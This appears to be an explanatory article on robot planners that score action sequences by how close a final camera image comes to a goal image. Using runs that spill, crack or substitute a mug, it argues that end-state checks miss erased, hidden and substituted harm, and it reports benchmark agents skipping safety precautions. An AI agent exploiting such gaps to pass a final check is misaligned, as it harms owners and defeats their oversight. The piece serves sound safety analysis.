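# Damage and Substitution That a Final-Image Check Cannot See

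## How an agent plans toward a picture of the goal

Goal-image planning controls a robot, or an agent in a simulator, by giving it a picture of the scene it should bring about. This picture, called the goal image, is the agent's only instruction. The agent's software predicts where different sequences of actions would lead, compares each predicted ending with the goal image, and carries out the sequence that comes closest. A system trained once can take on a new task as soon as somebody supplies a new picture, with no new reward to design. But each sequence is scored by how the scene looks at the end, so breaking something along the way or replacing the original object with a lookalike can leave the score unchanged.

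Suppose a robot arm stands beside a table and a shelf, with a blue mug on the table. The robot's owner gives it a photograph of the same corner on a tidier day, with the table clear and the blue mug on the shelf. A run consists of all the states and actions from the arm's first movement to its last.

### From camera image to prediction

Pixels are a poor basis for comparing scenes, because a small change in the light alters almost all of them, while moving the mug by a hand's width alters only a few. The software therefore passes each camera image through an encoder, a neural network that turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content tend to get similar embeddings. Many encoders cut the image into a grid of square patches and produce a separate list for each patch, which roughly preserves where things are. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested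 both kinds of embedding on Push-T, a benchmark in which a small disc has to push a T-shaped block into a given position. Planning succeeded in 90% of trials with patch embeddings and in 44% with a single summary list from the same encoder.

The other component is a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of a sequence of actions. In these systems it predicts embeddings rather than images. It takes the embedding of the current image and an action, and predicts the embedding of the camera image after that action. To predict further ahead, the system feeds each prediction back into the model with the next action, but errors grow as the sequence gets longer.

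World models of this kind learn from recordings of actions and their results. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and the arm's recorded positions, without labels for which task the arm was doing or whether it succeeded. Such training does not mark any outcome as better than another, so the goal image is the planner's only basis for ranking outcomes.

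### One planning cycle

Zhou and colleagues set out the procedure step by step. With the mug it goes like this:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the photograph of the tidy room into embeddings.
2. The planner draws a batch of candidate action sequences at random from a bell-shaped distribution. Most of them amount to aimless waving.
3. For each candidate, the world model predicts the embedding at the end of the sequence.
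4. The planner measures the distance between that last predicted embedding and the embedding of the goal image. This distance is the candidate's cost.
5. The planner keeps the few cheapest candidates, shifts the distribution toward them, and draws a new batch. After several rounds the candidates cluster around a sequence that should, according to the world model, end close to the picture.
6. The arm executes the first action of that sequence, or the first few. The camera takes a new image and the cycle starts again.

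Steps 2 to 5 are the cross-entropy method, a general search technique that Reuven Rubinstein introduced in the 1990s. It needs only a way to score candidates, but it takes a lot of computation. With 100 candidates in each of ten rounds, DINO-WM took 53 seconds to produce a plan on one graphics card. Because the world model is differentiable, a planner could in principle use less computation by following the gradient toward better scores. When Zhou and colleagues tried this on Push-T without replanning, it succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 86% for the cross-entropy method under the same conditions.

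Replanning (step 6) corrects for bad predictions. In a task where the agent had to pass through a doorway, replanning raised DINO-WM's success rate from 74% to 96%.

To predict the last embedding in a plan, the world model has to compute the ones before it, but the planner uses only the last one to compute the cost. A score computed only from the last predicted or observed state is called a terminal cost. "Last" here means the end of the current plan, which may come well before the end of the run. In one of the V-JEPA 2-AC tests, the planner looked only one action ahead, so it compared each predicted next view directly with the goal image. But the planner makes a new comparison in every cycle and doesn't carry over earlier costs.

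### What the cost rewards

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, write the cost in a form that is easy to take apart. Their encoder divides an image into 16 × 16 = 256 patches and gives each patch 1,280 numbers. Let z be the last predicted embedding and g the embedding of the goal image. Then

c(z, g) = (1 / ND) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ − gᵢⱼ)²

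where N = 256, D = 1,280, i runs over the patches and j over the numbers within a patch. In words: subtract each number in the goal's embedding from its counterpart in the prediction, square the difference, and average over all 327,680 positions. The cost is zero only when the two embeddings are identical. Squaring makes one large discrepancy count for more than many small ones that add up to the same total.

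So the formula rewards reaching a scene whose encoding matches the photograph's, patch by patch. It has no separate term for the mug. If the mug fills four patches, those patches make up about 1.6% of the average, the same as four patches of bare wall. The formula also has no terms for time, effort, force or the states along the way.

The formula can mislead even as a guide to the goal. In one of the two environments that Mylonas and Spyropoulos studied, a ball had to move between two rooms through a doorway. A position just across the wall from the goal looks nearly right, so it gets a low cost even though the ball still has a long way to travel. Planning with the plain formula solved 27 of 50 cases, including only 4 of the 23 in which the wall blocked the straight path. They then trained a small extra network to adjust the embeddings before the comparison, so that later moments of successful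 runs would tend to cost less than earlier ones. The planner then solved 49 of the 50 cases with the encoder and world model unchanged. The adjusted cost is a much better guide to the goal, but it is still a terminal cost.

### The systems that use it

DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC made the method widely known. DINO-WM showed that an agent can plan using a general-purpose image encoder with no further training of the encoder. Zhou and colleagues tested DINO-WM in six simulated environments and reported success rates of 90% to 98% in the four where they counted successes.

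V-JEPA 2-AC used the method to control real robot arms in two laboratories absent from its training data, with one ordinary camera. It sums absolute differences rather than squared ones, but otherwise plans as DINO-WM does. Assran and colleagues gave it ten trials per task in each laboratory. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. The pick-and-place tasks needed two intermediate pictures as well as the final one. Each action took 16 seconds of planning.

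Work published in 2026 has made the method faster and larger, mostly without changing how it scores plans. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) shrank the embedding of an image to 192 numbers by training the encoder and world model together. The system plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, and scores plans by the same squared distance to the goal. Other groups have built on it. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added measured physical states to the training and reached 98% on Push-T.

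In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models of up to 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, and ran more than 50,000 evaluation episodes. Larger models succeeded more often. Only models of 2 billion parameters or more kept the gripper closed after a grasp; the smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. Scaling improved the prediction, but the planner still works toward a single goal image, using a terminal distance and the cross-entropy method.

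*Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) applies a variation of the cycle to mobile robots, using a similarity score instead of the squared difference and running on a robot's onboard computer. In *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026) keep the cross-entropy method for navigation, but for manipulation they use a planner that generates a series of future embeddings and then works out the actions that connect them. Long tasks remain hard without intermediate images. In *PILOT*, Liu, Cui and Desingh (2026) found that planning straight toward the final image never succeeded on any of four real-robot tasks.

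### Two comparisons with the goal

Two separate comparisons with the goal are easy to confuse. Before the arm moves, the planner compares a predicted embedding with the embedding of the goal image to choose an action. People decide whether the run succeeded by a different test, which checks the state the agent actually reached and need not involve embeddings or images.

In *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026), the planner ranks candidates by embedding distance alone, but the success test uses positions from the simulator. In a cube-stacking task, the cube must be within 4 cm of its goal position and the robot's hand within 2 cm. When Hara and Suzuki estimated the hand's position from LeWorldModel's embeddings with a linear formula, the typical error was 3.2 cm. An embedding that coarse can leave the planner unable to distinguish an end state that passes the test from one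 that fails.

Such tests are standard. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) likewise counts a cube as delivered if it lies within 4 cm of the target. Researchers usually take the start and goal images from the same recorded demonstration, with the goal a little later than the start, which guarantees that some sequence of actions leads from one to the other. Outside the laboratory, the goal image would typically come from a single human demonstration or from software that generates intermediate goals, according to *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026).

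Hara and Suzuki pass a trial if the criterion holds at any step within the budget of 50, so a single state is enough, and it need not be the last.

A simulator can report the exact position of every object, but no such report is available in a living room, so the mug's owner will probably glance at the shelf, or at the last picture the robot's camera took, and compare it with the photograph. A final-image check is any test of success that looks only at the last camera image. It can expose a bad prediction, such as when the world model predicted that the mug would be on the shelf but it is still on the table. Neither this check nor the planner's cost function measures anything outside the picture.

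### Tasks defined by their end state

Researchers were defining tasks by their end states before these planners existed. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a standard task for embodied AI, the study of AI systems with a physical or simulated body. The agent receives a description of the goal and, relying on its own sensors, must bring the environment from a starting state into any one of a set of acceptable goal states. Setting a table, loading a dishwasher and tidying a bedroom all fit this definition. The goal description may be a list of object positions, a sentence, a set of logical conditions, a visit to the room in its finished state, or an image.

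Batra and colleagues expressly take no position on the states in between. This is a reasonable choice for a benchmark, since it allows very different methods to be compared on one scale. They also acknowledge some drawbacks. A goal image may be underspecified, because an object that isn't visible in it could acceptably go in many places out of view. They limit the proposal to rigid objects and objects with rigid moving parts, leaving out liquids and anything that involves cutting or destroying things. The proposal therefore covers putting the mug on the shelf but not pouring out the coffee first.

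Their scoring rule goes further than the definition. The main score is the share of target conditions that hold at the end, but they argue that an agent should get no credit for reaching the goal if it wrecks the rest of the room or breaks other objects. They therefore add a yes-or-no "do no harm" test, and an agent that fails it scores zero. The simplest version checks whether every object unrelated to the task is still where it was at the start, which is again a check on the final state. They also suggest a stricter version that would limit the forces or accelerations on objects during the run. The planning costs of DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC, LeWorldModel and RoboJEPA include the comparison with the goal but nothing equivalent to either version of the test.

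## Why the final image cannot tell a careful run from a harmful one

A goal-image planner scores a run using an embedding of the camera image of its final state. The final state, the image, and the embedding can each omit information about the run, and later steps cannot restore it. If a careful run and a harmful one produce the same final state, image, or embedding, they get the same score.

### The argument in symbols and in words

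Let h stand for a run, including everything that happens in the room and not just the robot's movements. Write end(h) for the state in which the run leaves the room, cam(s) for the camera's image of a state s, and enc(x) for the embedding of an image x. If g is the embedding of the goal image and c is the cost, the score of a run is

J(h) = c( enc( cam( end(h) ) ), g )

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) sets up the problem in much the same way. The agent receives an image rather than the state, and the cost applies to the final embedding.

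1. Many runs lead to one final state. There are different runs h₁ and h₂ with end(h₁) = end(h₂).
2. Many states give one image. There are different states s₁ and s₂ with cam(s₁) = cam(s₂).
3. Many images give nearly one embedding. There are different images x₁ and x₂ with enc(x₁) ≈ enc(x₂).

If two runs end in the same state, or in states that give the same image, then J(h₁) = J(h₂) exactly. If only their embeddings nearly coincide, the scores nearly coincide too. To see how nearly, let d be the square root of c, which behaves like an ordinary distance. The triangle inequality then gives

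| d(z₁, g) − d(z₂, g) | ≤ d(z₁, z₂)

so the two runs' distances from the goal cannot differ by more than the distance between their own embeddings.

Harm affects the score only if it changes the last embedding. Some harm does worsen the score. For example, a mug left in pieces on the table changes the state, the image and the embedding. But when a harmful run ends with the same embedding as a careful one, their scores are equal, and the planner favors neither.

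Further processing cannot distinguish two runs whose embeddings are identical. The small extra network that Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained can turn a slight difference between two embeddings into a large one, but it must give the same output for identical inputs.

Scoring predicted embeddings doesn't solve this problem either. A perfect world model would predict the embedding that the real chain produces, so it would reproduce all of the chain's losses. An imperfect one might score two such runs differently, but nothing in its training ties that difference to harm. Prediction errors can even reverse a correct ranking. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) replayed two plans for moving a cube from the same starting state. The embeddings of the real outcomes gave the successful plan the lower cost, 81 against 227, but the predicted embeddings gave the failed plan the lower cost,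 3 against 55.

Better prediction would fix that kind of error but not a fault in the score. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, separated the two by replacing the world model with the simulator, which predicts every outcome perfectly, and scoring plans by the true distance of the hand and objects from the target. With a planner that looked five steps ahead, success across sixteen tasks still fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five steps away to twenty. They studied distant goals rather than damage, but the same reasoning applies, because even a perfect forecast of the final image leaves out whatever that image does not show.

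### Five runs with one ending

Each of the robot's runs below ends with a blue mug on the shelf and a clear table, as in the owner's photograph.

| Run | What happens | Where the difference from run A disappears |
|---|---|---|
| A | The robot carries the mug to the shelf without damage. | – |
| B | It spills coffee and wipes it up with the last paper towels. | The spill: from run to state. The missing towels: from state to image. |
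| C | It cracks the mug on the side that ends up facing the wall. | From state to image. |
| D | It breaks the mug and shelves an identical one. | From run to state, or from state to image, depending on how one describes the state. |
| E | It leaves a chip in the rim that covers a few pixels. | From image to embedding, for the most part. |

Run B involves two harms. The spill is an erased harm, meaning that it happened during the run but its visible signs are gone by the last image. The used-up towels are a harm that remains in the final state, since the roll in the kitchen is empty after run B but not after run A. The camera points at the shelf and the table, so the final image is the same for both runs.

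The crack in run C is a hidden harm, meaning that it still exists at the end but the camera or encoder does not register it. A second camera behind the shelf would show the crack. But no matter how many extra cameras were switched on at the end, they would not show the spill in run B, at least at any ordinary resolution.

Run D is a substitution, in which a different object that looks the same replaces the original. If the description of the state says only that a blue mug of a certain height stands at a certain spot on the shelf, it fits runs A and D equally well and omits the difference between them. If the description also tracks numerical identity, meaning whether this is the very same mug as before, the two final states differ, but the image does not show the difference. The pieces in the bin also distinguish the two runs until somebody empties it.

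Run E gets furthest along the chain because the chip is in the image, where an owner who enlarges the photograph may spot it. A person checks the image itself, but the planner's score depends on the embedding, where the chip may make almost no difference.

### What a chip costs

The cost formula averages squared differences over all the patches of the image. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements.

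Suppose the chip falls within one of 256 patches and changes that patch's embedding by a mean squared difference of 1.0, while the other 255 patches stay exactly the same. The chipped mug, standing precisely where the photograph shows it, then costs

1.0 / 256 ≈ 0.0039

Now take an undamaged mug that stands a centimeter too far to the left. Its outline crosses eight patches and changes each of them by 0.25, a quarter of what the chip does to its patch. The cost is

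(8 × 0.25) / 256 ≈ 0.0078

The undamaged mug costs twice as much as the chipped one, so the planner would choose the chipped one.

This ranking depends on how many patches a change affects, not on the division by 256, which shrinks both costs equally. A chip affects very few patches, while a shift in the mug, the arm or the light can affect dozens. If a cloud passing over the window changed every patch by only 0.0039, it would add as much to the cost as the chip does. Errors of the same size in the world model's predictions could easily hide the chip's contribution.

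Lighting can matter this much in practice. In one failure that Zeng and colleagues examined, they had changed only the scene's appearance and left the robot, the cube and the goal where they were. The run succeeded when they restored the original appearance for the first planning step alone.

Real encoders, however, are usually transformers, which mix information between patches at every layer, so a chip in one corner can alter the numbers for patches far away. If it changed each of the other 255 patches by 0.01, together they would add about 0.01 to the cost, more than the chipped patch does. Mixing could also weaken the change in the chipped patch. The cost of an actual chip could therefore be higher or lower than 1/256, and finding it would take an experiment. The calculation doesn't apply to LeWorldModel, because Maes and colleagues compute its embedding from a single summary of the whole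 image. Whether a chip makes any difference there depends on what the encoder learned to include in the summary.

Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for the positions of the robot and the object in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*. They used a simulator to place a robot arm and an object independently of each other, in 30 arrangements for each task, then encoded the images into 256 patches and compared two errors. In the first, the hand was 5 cm out of place and the object was correctly placed. In the second, the hand was correctly placed and the object was just far enough off target to fail the task. Across nine tasks, the penalty for the misplaced hand was 2.6 to 14 times the penalty for the misplaced object. In the start and goal images they inspected, the robot filled about half the picture but accounted for 72% to 79% of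 the squared distance.

Even with the simulator replacing the world model, which ruled out prediction errors, the planner solved none of 72 episodes in which it had to move an object. These experiments didn't involve any damage, but if a plainly misplaced object can affect the image comparison so little compared with the arm, a chip in the object is likely to affect it even less.

Restricting the comparison to the object helps somewhat. *DOCK* (2026) reports that, in images without the arm, a distance computed over all patches barely tracked the object, with a correlation of at most 0.045. Averaging the features over the object's area raised the correlation to as much as 0.346, which is still weak.

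### Information that the distance leaves out

An encoder can lose a difference by leaving it out of the embedding, or by encoding it in a form that hardly affects the distance between embeddings.

The coarse hand positions that Hara and Suzuki found in LeWorldModel's embeddings are an example of the first possibility. The features of three large pretrained encoders were also too coarse for the task, with typical errors of 2.1 to 4.0 cm. When Hara and Suzuki added a training target to make the hand's position readable from LeWorldModel's embedding, the error fell to 0.14 cm. So the encoder could record the position precisely, but its original training hadn't required it to. The same fix would presumably work for chips, but somebody would have to think of chips beforehand and label them in the training data.

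The second possibility is that the embedding records the damage but the distance between embeddings barely reflects it. For example, an embedding might consist of just two numbers. The first is the mug's position, which typically varies by about 1. The second is 0.01 if the mug has a chip and 0 if it doesn't. Anyone who knows this encoding can tell with certainty from the second number whether the mug is chipped. But a chip adds only 0.01² = 0.0001 to the squared distance, while an ordinary difference in position adds about 1.

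Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) worked out the general case in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*. They define the metric leverage of a direction in the embedding as its average contribution to the squared distance between two randomly chosen embeddings, and show that this equals twice the variance along that direction. They also prove that a linear formula can recover the state perfectly from an embedding even though distances between embeddings have almost no correlation with distances between states.

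Their measurements show that real models can come close to this. The rank correlation between the two kinds of distance was 0.00 in LeWorldModel and 0.46 in DINO-WM for a cube-moving task, and 0.13 and 0.70 respectively for Push-T. Yet Hu and colleagues could recover most of the relevant state accurately from both models' embeddings.

*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) traces planning failures to the same cause. Planning succeeded in 90.8% of cases when the distance used only the part of the embedding that carried the task state, and in 1.7% when it used only the rest. With the plain distance over the whole embedding, even a much more extensive search succeeded in only 2.5% of cases.

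The resulting errors can be large. In another of the cube runs that Zeng and colleagues replayed, one plan left the cube 10 cm from its goal and another left it 1.5 cm away. They encoded images of the two real outcomes, so the scores did not depend on prediction. Lower scores are supposed to be better, but the 10 cm outcome scored 207 and the 1.5 cm outcome scored 345.

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) gives a Push-T example in which a planner searched hard for actions with a low predicted cost. It found actions with a predicted cost of 4.40, lower than the 4.75 of an expert's actions. But as the cost fell, the actions moved further from the expert's, and the largest was more than twice the size of the expert's largest.

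To find out what such plans led to, Pham and Bera trained a decoder, a small network that estimates the physical state from an embedding. Among actions close to the expert's, they found a region where the predicted embedding was near the goal's but the decoded state did not match the goal state. They then added the decoded mismatch to the cost. With the rest of the planner unchanged, the new cost led to a plan with a lower decoded error from 89% of starting points, but the average reduction was only 6.7%. Successes across four tasks rose from 182 to 193 out of 200 trials. Using the decoded state alone, without the embedding distance, produced only 104 successes.

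This is good evidence of a gap between matching an embedding and reaching a state, although the mismatch is the decoder's estimate rather than a measurement of where the objects ended up. The decoder also reads the same embedding that the cost uses, so it must return the same state for two identical embeddings. It can recover a difference that the distance underweights, which might help with run E if somebody trained it on chips. It can't recover the crack facing the wall in run C or the spill in run B, because the image the encoder receives doesn't show them.

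### Traces that the final state keeps

There is an objection to the first premise from physics. Under deterministic and reversible laws, such as those of classical mechanics, two different runs never end in exactly the same complete physical state. Anyone who knew the position and velocity of every particle could run the laws backward and recover what had happened. After run B, there are coffee molecules in the grain of the table and wet towels in the bin, and the robot's battery is a little emptier than after run A.

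The objection is correct about complete physical states, but people record only a short list of variables. The success test for Push-T uses the position of the disc and the position and angle of the block. An enormous number of runs end with the same values for all of these, including runs that scratched the table and runs that didn't. In a simulator, the premise can hold literally, because the listed variables are the complete state. If the program deletes the coffee when the robot wipes it up, no residue remains.

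The conclusion doesn't depend on the first premise alone. If "state" means the complete physical state, the difference the spill made between runs A and B survives the end of the run, but it disappears one step later, when the camera produces an image that shows a clean table.

In Reacher, a benchmark with a simulated two-joint arm, the state can retain information about past motion that the image doesn't show. The recorded joint angles don't reset after a full turn, so an arm that has gone around once has a different recorded angle from one that hasn't moved, although the two look the same. Hara and Suzuki point out that the recorded angle can't be worked out from the image. When they used it as an additional training target, planning did not improve.

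The objection is right that a harmful run usually leaves evidence somewhere. An investigator could swab the table, count the towels or look in the bin. Each of these measures more of the final state than one picture shows.

### Whether a better reward could express the aim

Another reply is that the score was poorly chosen. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximize a total of numerical rewards. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal or purpose can be expressed as maximizing such a total. If that's right, some reward expresses "put the mug on the shelf without harming anything", and the designer's job is to find it.

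A reward given at every step, based on the state at that step, could deduct points while there is coffee on the table, and wiping it up later would not restore them. A score that depends only on the final image is much more limited than rewards in general. Run B exploits a limit that a step-by-step reward wouldn't have, provided that the state includes the coffee.

But step-by-step rewards also have limits. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They considered three ways of defining a task: as a set of acceptable behaviors, as a ranking of behaviors, or as a ranking of whole runs, which covers how an agent reaches a goal as well as whether it does. For each definition, they proved that there are tasks that no such reward can express. One example is "always move in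 the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the agent's position. When they drew sets of acceptable behaviors at random for small environments, some were inexpressible under nearly all the conditions they tried.

The mug provides an example in which the arithmetic is short. Suppose the robot borrows one of two mugs and must later give back the same one, and the state at the moment of return doesn't record which one it borrowed. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for borrowing mug 1 and mug 2, and b₁ and b₂ the rewards for returning them. The two honest runs earn a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂. The two runs that swap the mugs earn a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁. But

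(a₁ + b₁) + (a₂ + b₂) = (a₁ + b₂) + (a₂ + b₁)

so the honest runs can't both earn more than both of the swaps, whatever numbers the designer picks. Abel and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which an agent has to choose a different action in each of two states.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identified exactly what a set of preferences must satisfy for rewards to express it. They start from preferences over histories, meaning whole sequences of observations and actions. If those preferences obey the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory, then there is a number u(h) that measures how good each history h is. The designer can define the reward for the next event t as the improvement it brings:

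r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the value of the whole run, including any spills. The drawback is that each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

A fifth axiom holds when the latest event is enough. Roughly, putting the same event before two possible continuations may shrink or preserve the difference in value between them, but may not reverse it. The borrowed mug example violates this axiom because returning mug 1 is better than returning mug 2 after borrowing mug 1, but worse after borrowing mug 2.

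The difficulty goes away if the state also records which mug the robot borrowed, because the reward for returning mug 1 can then depend on that record and the equation above no longer applies. Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel and others that resolves the two-state example by constructing a richer state. The reward hypothesis therefore still holds in a qualified form, and adding history to the state is a possible remedy for harms that a final image misses.

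However, it works only for history that somebody has observed. Bowling and colleagues distinguish rewards computed from the agent's own observations from rewards supplied by a designer, who may observe more. If the mug in run C cracked out of the camera's view, and nothing in the robot's images or actions reveals the crack, then no reward computed from the robot's record can penalize the damage, even one that uses the whole record. An owner who picks up the mug and turns it around can see the crack and penalize it.

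## Harm that is over, repaired or wiped up before the last image

Erased harm, such as the spill in run B, is over by the last image and leaves no visible sign there. It includes damage that the robot repairs, a mess that it cleans up, a danger that passes without injury, steps done in the wrong order, and pain or fright in a person or an animal. The problem that remains differs among these cases, and for some there is a fair argument that none remains.

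### What remains wrong in a restored scene

Suppose a robot arm knocks the front off a drawer and clips it back on so well that the drawer is as good as before. Compensation for damage usually aims to put the owner back where they would have been, and the robot has already done that. The extreme case is possible in a simulator. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent by rolling a simulated room back to the moment before an unsafe step and asking for a safer one, which undoes every consequence of the unsafe step. A real repair undoes less, because the owner may have needed the drawer in the meantime and the repair might have failed. An owner who never learns that the front came off also can't take that into account when deciding whether to keep the robot.

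Messes that the robot cleans up are easier to excuse, because a robot that had to avoid every spill could hardly cook. Once the floor is dry, the spill has mostly just used up time and cleaning supplies. Somebody could have slipped while the floor was wet, but that is an objection to the danger rather than to the mess.

Lee and colleagues' agent had to clean a dusty electric fan with a wet paper towel, and it proposed wiping the fan while it was switched on. If it had done so without an accident and then switched the fan off, the room would have ended up the same as after a careful run. A single run like this may involve no harm, since a risk of injury is not an injury, but people usually evaluate a robot to decide whether to let it carry on. If each wipe had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a shock (an invented figure), nearly all runs would end with a clean fan and nobody hurt, but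 a robot that did this every day would have a 31% chance of causing at least one shock within a year.

The wrong-order case comes from *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark for household agents. A robot has to put an apple on a plate that turns out to be stained. It can wipe the plate before putting the apple down or afterward, and either way the run ends with an apple on a clean plate. If the robot wipes the plate afterward and the apple has picked up dirt or bacteria, the harm still exists but is hidden. If the apple is still clean, the robot broke a rule without causing the problem the rule was meant to prevent, and the only remaining objection is the risk, as with the fan. A wrong order is therefore more a sign of possible harm than a harm in itself. It is also easy to define and to check automatically, which helps explain why there is more data on it than on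 the other forms.

Restoring the room doesn't undo pain or fright. If the arm swings past a child's face or catches the cat's tail, the experience itself is the harm. Forgetting a pain doesn't undo it either, since a patient who had surgery without an anesthetic, and then took a drug that erased the memory, was still in pain during the surgery. The argument that a forgotten pain leaves nothing to put right is more convincing for trivial cases, such as a moment's surprise that a person laughs off. A cat, unlike a person, also can't tell the owner what happened. Lu and colleagues' experiments provide no evidence on this form of harm, because their simulator models only the changes the agent causes and leaves out what people in the home are doing.

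### Conditions on the process and on the end state

Researchers who test household agents distinguish two types of safety condition. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*, define them formally. Let a₁, …, aₙ be the robot's actions, s₀ the starting state and sᵢ the state after action aᵢ. A process condition, c_proc, applies to each action in the state where the robot takes it. A termination condition, c_term, applies only to the last state. A run is safe if all of these hold:

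c_proc(a₁, s₀), c_proc(a₂, s₁), …, c_proc(aₙ, sₙ₋₁) and c_term(sₙ)

A robot that pours cleaning fluid straight onto the floor instead of onto a cloth violates a process condition (c_proc), because somebody could slip. Leaving the stove on after cooking violates a termination condition (c_term). An inspection of the last state can test c_term but not c_proc, and a final-image check can test only as much of c_term as the camera shows.

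Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRelBench*, formalize the wrong-order case. They pair each condition g with a risky action R(g), and require g to hold already when the robot takes that action:

if aₖ = R(g), then g holds in sₖ₋₁

For the apple, g is "the plate is clean" and R(g) is putting the apple on the plate. Wiping the plate afterward makes g true in the last state, sₙ, but not in the earlier state, sₖ₋₁.

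When IS-Bench checks a safety condition tends to depend on the type of hazard. In the benchmark's released files, Lee and colleagues counted 244 conditions that it checks once at the end and 77 that it checks during the run. It checks all 101 conditions about collisions and tripping at the end. These include closing a cabinet after taking something out, since an open door remains a hazard until somebody closes it. It checks all 21 conditions about electric shock during the run, because the danger arises while the robot is pouring, wiping or moving an appliance.

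### What IS-Bench measured

The agent in IS-Bench is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. It receives a written instruction and pictures of the scene from several cameras. At each step it picks one of 18 ready-made skills, such as opening or wiping something, and the simulator carries it out. The agent doesn't plan toward a goal image, but Lu and colleagues define task success by the final state, so their success rate is the pass rate of an end-state check that covers only the task.

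GPT-4o drafted the safety principles, and people then removed those that were very rare or hard to simulate. The benchmark has 161 household scenarios with 388 risks in ten categories. Of the safety conditions, 24.2% must hold before a risky step. For example, the agent must move an oil bottle off the stove before lighting a burner. The other 75.8% require a follow-up, such as turning the burner off after use. A run counts as a safe success if the agent completes the task and meets every condition that its actions triggered.

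The table gives results in percentages for two models, each given three prompts: a general reminder to consider safety, an instruction to identify the risks before planning, and a list of the actual conditions.

| Model | Prompt | Task success | Safe success | Before-step conditions met | Follow-up conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General reminder | 81.3 | 33.8 | 16.7 | 81.5 |
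| GPT-4o | Identify risks first | 53.8 | 33.8 | 44.8 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o | List of conditions | 76.3 | 67.5 | 94.1 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General reminder | 78.8 | 42.5 | 30.3 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Identify risks first | 75.0 | 52.5 | 62.9 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | List of conditions | 66.3 | 58.8 | 100.0 | 89.0 |

With the general reminder, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of its tasks but only 33.8% safely. The difference of 47.5 percentage points is not the share of runs in which a final check would miss something, because about three quarters of the conditions concern follow-up steps, and an agent that skips a follow-up often leaves the danger in place. If the burner is still on at the end, an inspection of the final state that includes the burner will find it.

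The before-step conditions are a cleaner test because a later step can restore the scene without meeting the condition. Both models did far worse on them than on the follow-up conditions. GPT-4o met 16.7% of the before-step conditions it triggered and 81.5% of the follow-up conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 30.3% and 90.5%, respectively.

These percentages come from small samples. Every success rate for the two models is a multiple of 1/80, so both apparently ran on only 80 of the 161 scenarios. The before-step scores are consistent with GPT-4o meeting 6 of 36 conditions and Gemini 2.5 Pro meeting 10 of 33. By the same estimate, GPT-4o missed 30 before-step conditions and 15 follow-up conditions, and Gemini missed 23 and 8. Before-step conditions therefore accounted for most of the failures, although they were a minority of the conditions.

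However, not all of these failures are erased harms, because a missed precaution can still be visible in the end state. Lee and colleagues describe an agent that had to put a peach on a dirty plate. It put the peach down without wiping the plate and stopped, so the plate was still dirty at the end. The failure would have been invisible in the end state only if the agent had then cleaned up. IS-Bench scores don't separate runs in which that happened, so they show that agents often skip precautions, but not how often they restore the scene afterwards.

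Lu and colleagues suggest that precautions were much harder than follow-ups because a model can work out many follow-ups from the text record of its own actions. If it turned the burner on, for example, it should turn it off. To take a precaution, it has to look at the scene and notice the stain or the oil bottle. The other two prompts support this explanation. When the prompt listed the conditions, GPT-4o met 94.1% of the before-step conditions and Gemini 2.5 Pro met all of them, so the models could usually carry out a precaution once they knew about it. No such list exists in an ordinary kitchen. When the models had to identify the risks themselves, GPT-4o named only 53.3% of the hazards and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 65.7%. GPT-4o also completed far fewer tasks with that prompt, and its safe success didn't improve.

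In other experiments, by contrast, most failures were still present at the end. Huang and colleagues tested text-only language-model planners and found markedly more violations of termination conditions than of process conditions. Lee and colleagues found something similar after training Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, to choose safer steps. The trained agent completed 19 of 32 test tasks, 10 of them unsafely, and in 9 of those 10 runs a hazard remained at the end. A thorough inspection of the end state would have caught nearly all of that agent's unsafe completions. How much such an inspection misses therefore depends on the agent and on which conditions the benchmark's designers wrote down.

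### Results with newer models

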